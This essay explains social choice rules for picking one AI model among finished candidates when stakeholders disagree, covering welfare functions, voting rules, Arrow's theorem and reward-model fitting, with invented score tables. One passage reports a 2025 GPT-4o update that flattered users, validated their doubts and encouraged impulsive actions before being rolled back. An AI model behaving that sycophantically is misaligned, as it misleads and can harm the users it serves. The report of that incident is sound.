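# Choosing an AI model for people who disagree: social choice rules at model selection, and whether the rule changes the choice

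## What does it mean to aggregate preferences when choosing a model?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach one decision when its members want different things. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how the rankings of many individuals could yield one ranking for society. Researchers have since applied the question to artificial intelligence. One practical version of it arises when a developer or buyer can deploy only one of several finished models and knows that the people who will use it disagree about which is best.

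Suppose a company has trained three versions of a chat assistant and asked users in three age groups to score each version from 0 to 10. The numbers here are invented.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 35 to 54 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 55 and over | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean of the three groups | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

The three versions are the *candidate pool*, the finite set of finished models from which the company must choose one. Each age group is a *stakeholder*, meaning a person or group whose preferences over the models count in the choice. The three rows of group scores form a *score table*, with a row for each stakeholder, a column for each model, and a number in each cell for how well that model serves that stakeholder. The company uses the table at the *selection stage*, when it picks one model after training. A *social choice rule* is any fixed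 procedure for picking a winner from the stakeholders' preferences. One such rule picks the version with the highest mean score, which is version A. Another compares the versions only by the score of their worst-served group, and it picks version C.

Real users split like this. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models by having 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models side by side and say which they preferred. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The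 overall ranking weights each group by its share of the census population, which is a reasonable choice about how much each group's preferences should count.

Someone also has to decide whose preferences to count. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) define stakeholders broadly as everyone a system affects, which can mean the general public. They exclude the company that builds the system because it makes the final decision anyway.

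Even under a fixed rule, the choice of model can depend on whose ratings are counted. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of 21 models by 1,500 people, collected in late 2023. It also simulates small panels that pick the model with the highest mean rating among their own members, and measures how well that model suits everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly, and panels drawn from one demographic group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In the American data, a panel of 100 white participants appeared to do better for the whole population on average than a representative panel of 100, but non-white participants fared worse under it. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared among up to four models.

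### Where the candidates come from

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training adjusts its numerical parameters, so they already have a pool of candidates to choose from. The developers of PLaMo 2, a language model with a focus on Japanese, saved a checkpoint every 0.25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while extending the model's ability to handle long texts. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), they scored every checkpoint on finding facts in long passages and on general Japanese writing, then released the one that best balanced the two scores. That checkpoint may not have been the best at finding facts. Balancing the scores is an aggregation rule, although it combines measures of ability rather than people's preferences.

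*Paritok-4B* (2026), which documents a model that compresses text for coding agents, is unusually open about how its team chose which checkpoint to release. The team compared the last five checkpoints on fresh data rather than by training loss, the quantity that training minimises, because the loss measured agreement with another model's output and not usefulness to an agent. The five were within three points of one another on one of the main measures. The team expects a reader who repeats the comparison to pick step 2,200, but it released step 2,000 because only that checkpoint passed all four of its tests on real work.

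The criterion for choosing a checkpoint can also determine which checkpoints exist, because many developers use it to decide when to stop training. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separately varied the training loss, the selection criterion and the measure of final quality across 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. No selection criterion was best throughout, and the ranking of the criteria changed considerably when the researchers also used them to decide when to stop training.

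Developers also train the same model several times with different settings or a different random seed (the number that fixes arbitrary matters such as the order of the training examples). *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that results varied noticeably with the seed and that the developers kept the best single run at each model size. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an openly documented family of language models, the developers tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each training step. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that they shortlisted checkpoints on benchmarks and then put informal "vibe-test" questions to each one. From this stage they kept a weighted merge of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. So the pool of candidates is not always fixed when selection begins, because developers can merge two candidates into a new one.

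Some pools exist because the trade-off is unsettled. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a *policy*, a rule for acting, from numerical rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a dammed lake. Farmers downstream want water stored for the dry season, people on the shore want the level low enough to avoid floods, and the power plant has its own needs. Each policy for the dam gates has a list of values, one per objective. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. If each stakeholder cares about exactly one objective, each policy's list of values is a column of a score table, and moving from one column on the front to a different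 one always makes some stakeholder worse off.

The name "selection stage" comes from research of this kind. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) describes three phases for cases where the user's preferences aren't known in advance. In the learning phase, an algorithm computes a set of policies, each optimal for some possible preferences. In the selection phase, the preferences become known and the user picks a policy, which the system runs in the execution phase. The user in these accounts is often one person, but in the lake example from Hayes and colleagues, a local council or government chooses on behalf of everyone around the lake. They argue for setting the trade-off after training, partly because engineers who fix it beforehand make a decision that belongs to the council.

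Finally, an organisation that trains no models can still choose from a pool of models that other companies sell, such as the 28 that Petrova and colleagues compared. A buyer usually has little say in how the models were made, so its users' preferences can count mainly when it selects one.

### The average is already a rule

Ordinary model selection works like this. The developer holds back some data from training, scores every candidate on it, and keeps the one with the highest average. Few people would describe that as voting. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show why it is nonetheless a social choice whenever the data points are people. They start from a general formula for social welfare:

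welfare of a model = average over people of (weight of the person × benefit to the person)

If the benefit is 1 when the model's prediction about a person is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and everyone has a weight of 1, the formula becomes plain accuracy. Choosing the most accurate model therefore means applying the *utilitarian rule*, which picks the model with the highest sum or mean of benefits, and assuming that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone. Rosenfeld and Xu treat correct predictions as a scarce good. No available model is right about everyone, so choosing a model means choosing who gets the correct predictions.

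The equal weights apply to test items, however, not to groups. In the invented example above, suppose that people aged 55 and over supply 60% of the test conversations and the other two groups 20% each. The averages become 4.0 for version A, 4.6 for B and 4.4 for C, so B wins. If the oldest group supplies 80% and the others 10% each, the averages are 2.5, 3.8 and 4.2, and C wins. Any of the three versions can therefore have the "highest average on held-out data", even if no user's preferences change. A developer who never thought about weights has still weighted each group by the share of the test set it happened to supply.

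OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a rare public account of how a large company selects a model, shows how much a decision can depend on an average. A candidate model at OpenAI goes through benchmark tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks, and then a trial with a small number of users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o did well on the benchmarks, and the users in the trial liked it on the whole, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and within days the company went back to the earlier one.

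Averaging isn't clearly to blame for this, because nobody had measured sycophancy in the pre-launch tests, and no rule can recover what is missing from the scores. But the company also changed how it combines evidence. It committed to blocking a launch on qualitative grounds even when the user trial looks good, which gives the testers' worries something closer to a veto.

### Where selection sits in development

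Human preferences have usually already shaped the models a developer is choosing between. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, and developers then typically tune it on examples of good responses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) outlines the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses to predict which ones people would choose. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. When the raters disagree, the scores reflect some compromise among them, usually one that nobody chose. Training methods vary.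 Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, and the developers of *Olmo 3* follow it with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Bachmann and colleagues identify the stages of this process where a wider public could have a say: deciding whether to build the system at all, collecting and labelling data, choosing the architecture (the design of the network), setting the training objective, tuning the model, deciding whether to deploy it, and adjusting its behaviour in use. They match most of these stages to problems that voting theorists have already studied. For example, writing a list of principles for a model to follow resembles electing a committee, since several principles must be chosen together. They treat the choice of architecture and training settings as a single-winner vote, in which exactly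 one of many feasible options must be chosen.

They also acknowledge that developers can cite technical constraints to set public opinion aside altogether. As remedies, they suggest putting only sufficiently capable options on the ballot, or letting stakeholders strike out options they find unacceptable instead of picking the winner.

Choosing among finished models has the same form as that vote but comes later. It differs from the deployment decision on the map, which is about whether a single system has met standards agreed beforehand. In a vote on architecture, people judge a planned system by its likely properties, such as energy use or how easy its output will be to explain. With finished models, they can try each one and score what it does, which makes a score table possible.

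### Models, responses and leaderboards

Some experiments on social choice rules in AI use whole models as the options, while others use single responses to a prompt, which are also what raters compare during training. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it would be hopeless to treat every possible setting of a network's parameters as an option, because nobody could survey them all. A short list of finished models or of responses avoids this problem.

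A choice of model lasts longer than a choice of response, however. Each prompt brings a new choice of response, so a group that loses on one question may win on the next. Bachmann and colleagues propose checking over time whether the same group keeps losing. They think elaborate voting at the moment of use is typically infeasible and would have people settle general principles in advance. A model is chosen once and then used for every prompt, so in the invented example, users aged 55 and over who get version A are stuck with it until the company chooses again. A rule that makes little difference to the choice of responses could therefore still matter for the choice of models, and the reverse is also possible.

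Leaderboards often rank the same models a buyer would consider, but they order all of them, while a buyer needs only a winner. In the ranking by Petrova and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, while many of the models lower down were statistically indistinguishable from one another. A new rule could easily reorder those lower models without changing the choice of a buyer who wanted only the top one.

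## Which rules can pick the winner, and what does each assume?

Suppose five stakeholders score four models from 0 to 10. These invented scores make well-known rules disagree.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Stakeholder 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Stakeholder 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

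We assume for now that a 7 means the same from everyone and a 0 means the model is useless to that person. The utilitarian rule picks A, which has the highest total. The *Nash rule*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies each model's scores instead of adding them, and picks B. The *egalitarian rule*, also called maximin or Rawlsian, compares only each model's lowest score and picks C. Each rule uses a *welfare function*, a formula that turns all the stakeholders' scores for a model into one number.

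A *voting rule* uses only each stakeholder's ranking of the models. From best to worst, stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 rank them A, B, C, D, stakeholder 4 ranks them B, C, D, A, and stakeholder 5 ranks them C, B, D, A. *Plurality* picks the model with the most first places, which is A. A also beats every other model by three to two in head-to-head votes, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. The *Copeland rule* picks the model that wins the most head-to-head votes, so it picks A here, and it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The *Borda rule* gives a model one point each time a stakeholder ranks another model below it, and picks the model with the most points, which is B.

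| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 33 | 31 | 25 | 18 | A |
| Nash (product) | 2,000 | 7,203 | 3,125 | 512 | B |
| Egalitarian (lowest score) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | C |
| Plurality (first places) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda (points) | 9 | 11 | 8 | 2 | B |

Every stakeholder prefers both B and C to D, so none of these rules would choose D, but its presence still affects the outcome. If the developer withdraws D and nobody changes their mind about the other three, A and B tie under the Borda rule with 6 points each. With D in the pool, B got two points that A didn't, because stakeholders 4 and 5 rank D below B but above A.

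### Between the sum and the lowest score

The first three rules belong to one family, the *p-means*. For n stakeholders with positive scores x₁ to xₙ, the formula is

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, which ranks models as the sum does. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the nth root of the product of the scores as p approaches 0, so p = 0 stands for the Nash rule. As p approaches minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest score.

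| p | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.60 | 6.20 | 5.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.5 | 5.67 | 6.07 | 5.00 | 3.55 |
| 0 | 4.57 | 5.91 | 5.00 | 3.48 |
| −1 | 2.78 | 5.53 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| −3 | 1.64 | 4.68 | 5.00 | 2.99 |
| minus infinity | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Lowering p gives more weight to a point gained by someone who has few. With p = 0.5, the formula adds up square roots, so raising a score from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, while raising one from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls rules that add up scores raised to a power between 0 and 1 prioritarianism. Each of these rules ranks models in the same order as the p-mean whose p equals that power.

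C wins when p is below about −2.2, B wins from there until p is between 0.73 and 0.74, and A wins above that. A modest departure from the utilitarian rule is therefore enough to make A lose, whereas B wins under a wide range of views about how much low scores should count.

Another way to move from the sum to the minimum is to take a weighted average of the mean score and the lowest score. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate shared systems such as power grids, includes this rule. In the worked table, A and B tie when the lowest score has a weight of one sixth, and B and C tie when it has a weight of three eighths.

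*Generalised Gini welfare* is a weighted sum of everyone's scores, sorted from lowest to highest. The lowest score gets the largest weight, and the weights never increase as the scores rise. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the egalitarian one. One standard choice of weights for five people is 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 25. With these weights, the sum equals the mean score multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. B comes first with 5.56, ahead of C with 5, A with 4.52 and D with 3.28. Hall and colleagues warn against using the Gini coefficient alone. A model that everyone scores 1 is perfectly equal, so a developer who only minimised inequality would prefer it to B, even though it is worse for every stakeholder.

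The egalitarian rule also has a flaw. Suppose a fifth model scored (9, 9, 9, 5, 5). Three people would be much better off with it than with C and nobody would be worse off, yet the two models tie because both have a lowest score of 5. *Leximin* fixes this by comparing the lowest scores, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on until two scores differ. Here the third-lowest scores are 9 and 5, so the new model wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Rawls endorsed this version.

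### Arguments for the sum, the minimum and the product

In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that benefits should be added up. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for doing so.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is about choices between lotteries, so applying it here means imagining that the developer could also choose its model by lottery. The theorem assumes that each stakeholder ranks lotteries by expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. It also assumes that the developer does the same on behalf of the group, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every stakeholder is. Under these assumptions, the developer ranks the models by a weighted sum of the stakeholders'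 utilities.

An example with two people and two models shows how the assumptions rule out the egalitarian rule. One model scores 10 for the first person and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. The egalitarian rule ranks the models equally because the lowest score is 0 either way. A coin toss between them gives each person 5 on average, so an egalitarian who looks at expected scores prefers the toss to either model. But under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good options is as good as each of them, so the toss can't be better. It is debatable whether this counts against the egalitarian or against the theorem, since many people think a coin toss is fairer.

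Kenneth Arrow and Rawls made a different objection, that utilities derived from gambles merely reflect how people feel about gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that the gambles can also show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. For example, stakeholder 4 gains 3 points in moving from A to C and 2 points from C to B. If the scores are utilities of this kind, stakeholder 4 would rather have C for certain than an even chance of A or B. A ranking of the models can't show this strength of preference. Philosophers still dispute whether the strength of a preference can be treated as the size of a benefit.

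Most people would make a simpler complaint about A, that it wins by two points in total but leaves two of the five stakeholders with almost nothing. Harsanyi also had an answer to this, in 1953. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five would expect a score of 6.6 from A and 6.2 from B, and so would choose A out of self-interest.

Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, but he concluded that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit those who have least. Harsanyi attacked this in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has a tedious job offer at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Someone who always avoids the worst possible outcome must refuse the better job, because the plane might crash. Rawls had already written in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for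 choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second.

That answers the plane example, but a harder case remains. If model C scored 3.1 with everyone instead of 5, the egalitarian rule would still pick it over B, even though stakeholder 5 would gain only 0.1 points and the other four would lose 3.9 points each. Defenders can answer that Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and about resources he called primary goods, such as income and liberties, rather than about satisfaction. That is fair to Rawls, but it means that anyone who uses the rule to choose software needs a separate argument for it.

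The product comes from the theory of bargaining. In Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, two people can cooperate in several ways, and each possible bargain is a point on a graph of their gains. Zero means no deal. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of one person's gains by ten must make no difference. Nash adds three conditions:

- The two never settle on a bargain if another would be better for both.
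- If the set of possible bargains is symmetric between them, they gain equally.
- If some bargains become unavailable but the one they would have agreed on remains, they still agree on it.

The only solution that meets all of these conditions is the bargain with the largest product of gains. To prove this, we can rescale the two utilities so that this bargain sits at the point (1, 1). Because any two bargains can be mixed by lottery, the graph has no gaps or dents, so no bargain has gains that add up to more than 2. We can then draw a larger, symmetric region that contains every bargain and has the line of total gain 2 as its edge. The first two conditions select (1, 1) in that region, and the third implies that (1, 1) is also the solution for the original, smaller set.

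Nash illustrates the result with Bill and Jack, who barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the total would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56.

Applying this rule to a pool of models rather than a barter raises two doubts. First, the proof needs a range of options without gaps, and four finished models have nothing between them, so it doesn't apply unless the developer is willing to draw its model at random. Another argument for the product, described below, needs no lotteries. Second, the result depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the developer already runs a model that everyone scores 3 and would keep it if it chose none of the new ones. Relative to that score, A and D leave some people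 with a loss, and B gives stakeholder 5 no gain. Only C makes everyone better off, so the Nash rule picks it.

Some critics reject Nash's third condition because what people could have hoped for may affect what they accept. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's conditions with four that lead to a different unique solution for two people. This solution gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had. A finite pool will rarely contain a model that equalises the fractions, so the natural adaptation is to pick the model whose smallest fraction is largest. The best available scores in the worked table are 10, 10, 10, 7 and 5. The smallest fractions are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for D, so the rule picks B again.

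### Borda against Condorcet

If people can rank the models but can't meaningfully score them, none of these formulas will work. The main alternatives go back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet, who disagreed about what can be inferred from a ranking.

*Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) quotes Borda's 1781 argument for equal steps between places. Borda reasoned that if a voter ranks three candidates, nothing in the ranking shows that the middle one is closer to the top than to the bottom, so the only reasonable course is to treat the two gaps as equal. In the worked table this assumption is wrong, but not by much, since stakeholder 1's scores fall by 3, then 2, then 1.

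Condorcet replied that the rule "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments". Borda's rule decides between Peter and Paul partly by counting votes that compare one of them with Jack. Model D corresponds to Jack here. A majority prefers A to B, and B wins on points only because of where people ranked the other models.

Borda's defenders can say that those other comparisons are evidence. Stakeholders 4 and 5 put A below even D, which suggests that they strongly dislike it, while stakeholders 1 to 3 put B immediately after A. But this evidence depends on who chose the pool of models. A developer could keep a weak model like D in the pool just to help B win.

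Ambuehl and Bernheim tested how people choose on behalf of a group. Their participants saw how five people ranked three options, such as ways of dividing up work tasks, and chose one for the group, knowing that the choice might take effect. Most behaved as if they gave points for each place in the ranking, and few followed the majority. More than 60% gave more weight to improvements near the bottom of the ranking than to improvements near the top, which favours compromise options even more than Borda's equal steps do. Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden gave very similar results.

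The same experiment bears on the puzzle of D. Participants tended to keep their choice when the researchers withdrew an option they had not chosen but left it in the displayed rankings. They often changed their choice when the researchers also deleted that option from the rankings. People seem to use a bad option to gauge how much others dislike the remaining ones, as the Borda rule does. This is evidence about what people find reasonable, and Condorcet could answer that they are mistaken.

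Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty. If stakeholders 1 and 2 falsely report the ranking A, D, C, B, the points become 9 for A, 8 for C, 7 for B and 6 for D, and their favourite, A, wins. Borda reportedly said that the method was intended for honest men. Switching to another voting rule offers only limited protection. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule accepts all possible rankings, always names a single winner and can elect at least three different options, somebody can gain by misreporting in some situations, unless one voter alone decides the winner.

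Condorcet's position is easiest to defend when there are only two models. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only method that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote. Condorcet offered another defence, now called the jury theorem. If a question has a correct answer, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. For example, five voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68% of the time. This defence applies only when voters disagree because some of them are mistaken, so it doesn't cover Stakeholder 4, who is right that A serves them badly.

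With three or more models, majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one stakeholder ranks three models in the order X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each model wins one pairwise comparison, so the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie.

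Supporters of majority voting reply that preferences often have too much structure for this to happen. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that it can't happen if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. The worked table has this property, with the models in the order A, B, C, D. If the number of voters is odd and they are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Here that is A, the favourite of three of the five voters.

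The remaining objection also applies to the utilitarian rule, but it is more severe here because a majority vote ignores how much anyone stands to lose. Stakeholders 4 and 5 could score A at 0 and B at 10 without changing the result. One remedy is to give each person votes in proportion to their stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed this maximises total utility in a choice between two options. But whoever sets the weights must compare different people's stakes, which requires more information than a ranking provides.

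Simpler ballots carry even less information. Under plurality, an option can win even though a majority prefers each of the others to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where 34% rank three options x, y, z, another 33% rank them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, y, x. Option x wins with 34% of the first places, although the other 66% prefer both alternatives to it. The best defence of plurality is the practical one that ballots sometimes record only first choices. *Approval voting* lets each person mark every option they find acceptable, but the outcome depends on where they draw the line. If the five stakeholders approve every model they score at least 5, C wins. If the line is at 7, B wins, and if it is at 8, A wins.

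### Arrow's theorem

Each voting rule so far has had some defect, and Arrow proved in 1951 that this is unavoidable. The theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group. It sets five conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Ordering*: the group's ranking covers all the options and contains no circles.
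- *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

For a finite group of two or more people and a pool of three or more options, no rule meets all five.

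A change to model D can produce the kind of reversal that the fourth condition forbids. Suppose the developer retrains D and its scores become (8, 4, 4, 1, 0), while the scores of A, B and C stay the same. Stakeholder 1 now ranks D second, between A and B, and stakeholders 4 and 5 rank it last. Every stakeholder still ranks A and B in the same order, but A now has 11 Borda points, B 10, C 7 and D 2, so the winner changes from B to A.

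Arrow's independence condition concerns what happens when the pool of options stays the same but people rank them differently. People often explain independence with a slightly different case, deleting an option, as when withdrawing D earlier made A and B tie.

Head-to-head majority voting fails only the ordering condition, because its results can form circles, and the Borda rule fails only independence. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning from human preferences, presents a weaker form of independence that the Borda rule satisfies. It allows the choice between two options to depend also on how many others each person ranks between them. Retraining D changed that number for stakeholders 1, 4 and 5, so the new winner is legitimate under the weaker condition. Condorcet would not have accepted this amendment, but it is reasonable for someone who already accepts Borda's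 view that distance in a ranking carries information.

### What the scores have to mean

The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules seem to escape Arrow's theorem. The totals for A and B are 33 and 31 whatever anyone thinks of D, and their products and lowest scores don't depend on D either. These rules escape because they use information that Arrow excluded. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so in his theorem a rule can use the fact that stakeholder 4 prefers B to A, but not the fact that stakeholder 4 is worse off under A than stakeholder 1 is.

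The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a rule can avoid Arrow's impossibility if one person's ratings can be compared with another's. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help by itself, because the impossibility still holds when there is no way to relate one person's scale to another's.

Harsanyi separates comparisons of *levels*, such as "stakeholder 5 is worse off than stakeholder 1", from comparisons of *differences*, such as "stakeholder 4 loses more from the switch than stakeholder 1 gains". The utilitarian rule needs only comparisons of differences. If stakeholder 5 adds 10 to every score, all four totals rise by 10 and A still wins. The egalitarian rule needs only comparisons of levels, so its choice stays the same if we transform everyone's scores in the same way, as long as higher scores stay higher. Such a transformation can change the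 utilitarian ranking. For example, if the true benefits are the square roots of the scores, the totals become 11.9 for A and 12.3 for B, which puts B ahead of A.

Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont with Louis Gevers, later built on this to work out which kinds of rule each kind of information allows. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) combines their results in a single theorem, which Hall and colleagues refine. All these researchers keep Arrow's conditions, restated for scores, and ask which welfare functions give the same ranking when the scores change in ways that carry no information. The table below combines their results with the prioritarian case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its last column assumes that all stakeholders count equally wherever the rule permits it.

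| What the scores support | Rules that remain | Choice in the worked table |
|---|---|---|
| Private scales, no comparison between people | Dictatorship only | A, B or C, depending on the dictator |
| Private scales, plus a benchmark outcome from which to measure gains | Nash rule | B, if the benchmark is 0 for everyone |
| Comparable differences | Weighted sum | A |
| Comparable levels | The score at one fixed position, such as the lowest or the median | C for the lowest, B for the second lowest, A for the rest |
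| Comparable levels and differences | The mean plus a term for how the scores are spread | A, B or C, depending on the term |
| Levels, differences and a common, meaningful zero | The p-means become available as well | A, B or C, depending on p |

The second row shows how to derive the product without lotteries. It relaxes independence slightly, letting the ranking of two models also depend on one fixed benchmark, such as having no service at all. Gains above the benchmark can then be multiplied. Changing the units of anyone's scale multiplies every model's product by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The Nash rule therefore suits cases where nobody knows how to relate one person's points to another's. But it still needs a benchmark to serve as zero, and the choice of benchmark can matter a lot, as the earlier example of an existing model that everyone scores 3 shows.

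Comparable levels are equally consistent with judging a model by its worst-served stakeholder, as the egalitarian rule does, and with judging it by its best-served one. Hall and colleagues arrive at the egalitarian rule by adding an equity condition, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse if it leaves their order unchanged and affects nobody else. Among the rules that judge a model by a single position in the ordering of stakeholders, only the egalitarian rule meets this condition. This argument defends the egalitarian rule without relying on attitudes to risk, as Rawls wanted to do.

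When both levels and differences are available, a rule can compromise by using a weighted average of the mean and the lowest score. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Gevers added several conditions, among them that all people count equally, that the best-off person doesn't always get their way, and that people who are indifferent between all the options have no effect on the ranking. Only leximin and the utilitarian rule satisfy all the conditions, apart from differences in how the utilitarian rule breaks ties. The weighted average fails the condition about indifferent people because, if someone scores every model 0, the lowest score is 0 for every model and the choice depends only on the mean.

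Harsanyi points out that if each person's scale measures differences properly and levels are comparable between people, then differences are comparable between people too. Two points on stakeholder 1's scale can be matched with two points at the same levels on stakeholder 5's. The distance between the points must also match, which determines how units on one scale convert to units on the other. So anyone who treats the scores as proper measurements and compares the lowest of them already has the information that the utilitarian rule needs, and can reject that rule only for moral reasons, not for lack of data.

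All of this assumes that comparisons between people are meaningful. Arrow doubts this because nobody has access to another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that people make such comparisons without much difficulty, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. They do so by imagining having the other person's circumstances, tastes, upbringing and character. These judgements can easily be wrong, especially about people from a very different background, but in Harsanyi's view that does not make them meaningless.

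Harsanyi admits that an outsider may have no way to tell whether admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. One could avoid this guesswork by convention, giving everyone's favourite option the same top score and everyone's least favourite the same bottom score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes comparison possible but not obviously fair, since it treats a person who is content with cheap food and one who is satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets what they want.

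## How does aggregating at selection differ from aggregating in the training loss?

A developer can apply any of these rules to a pool of finished models, but training has usually applied one already. A reward model's scores reflect some compromise among the raters, and the method of fitting those scores determines how much each side of a disagreement counts.

### The usual loss is a Borda count

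Developers most often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If responses y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), the formula predicts that a rater will prefer y with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for each comparison in the data is

−log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other response)

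The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average loss.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. The proof covers an ideal case with one prompt, a finite list of responses, unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and rewards that can take any value for each response. P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z.

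1. Raise r(y) slightly and see how the loss changes. Against an opponent z, the comparisons that y wins contribute P(y, z) × (σ(r(y) − r(z)) − 1) to the slope, and those it loses contribute (1 − P(y, z)) × σ(r(y) − r(z)). These add up to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share of raters who prefer y minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, the average slope over all opponents is zero. So the predicted win rate of y, averaged over opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The actual average is the Borda score of y on a scale from 0 to 1.
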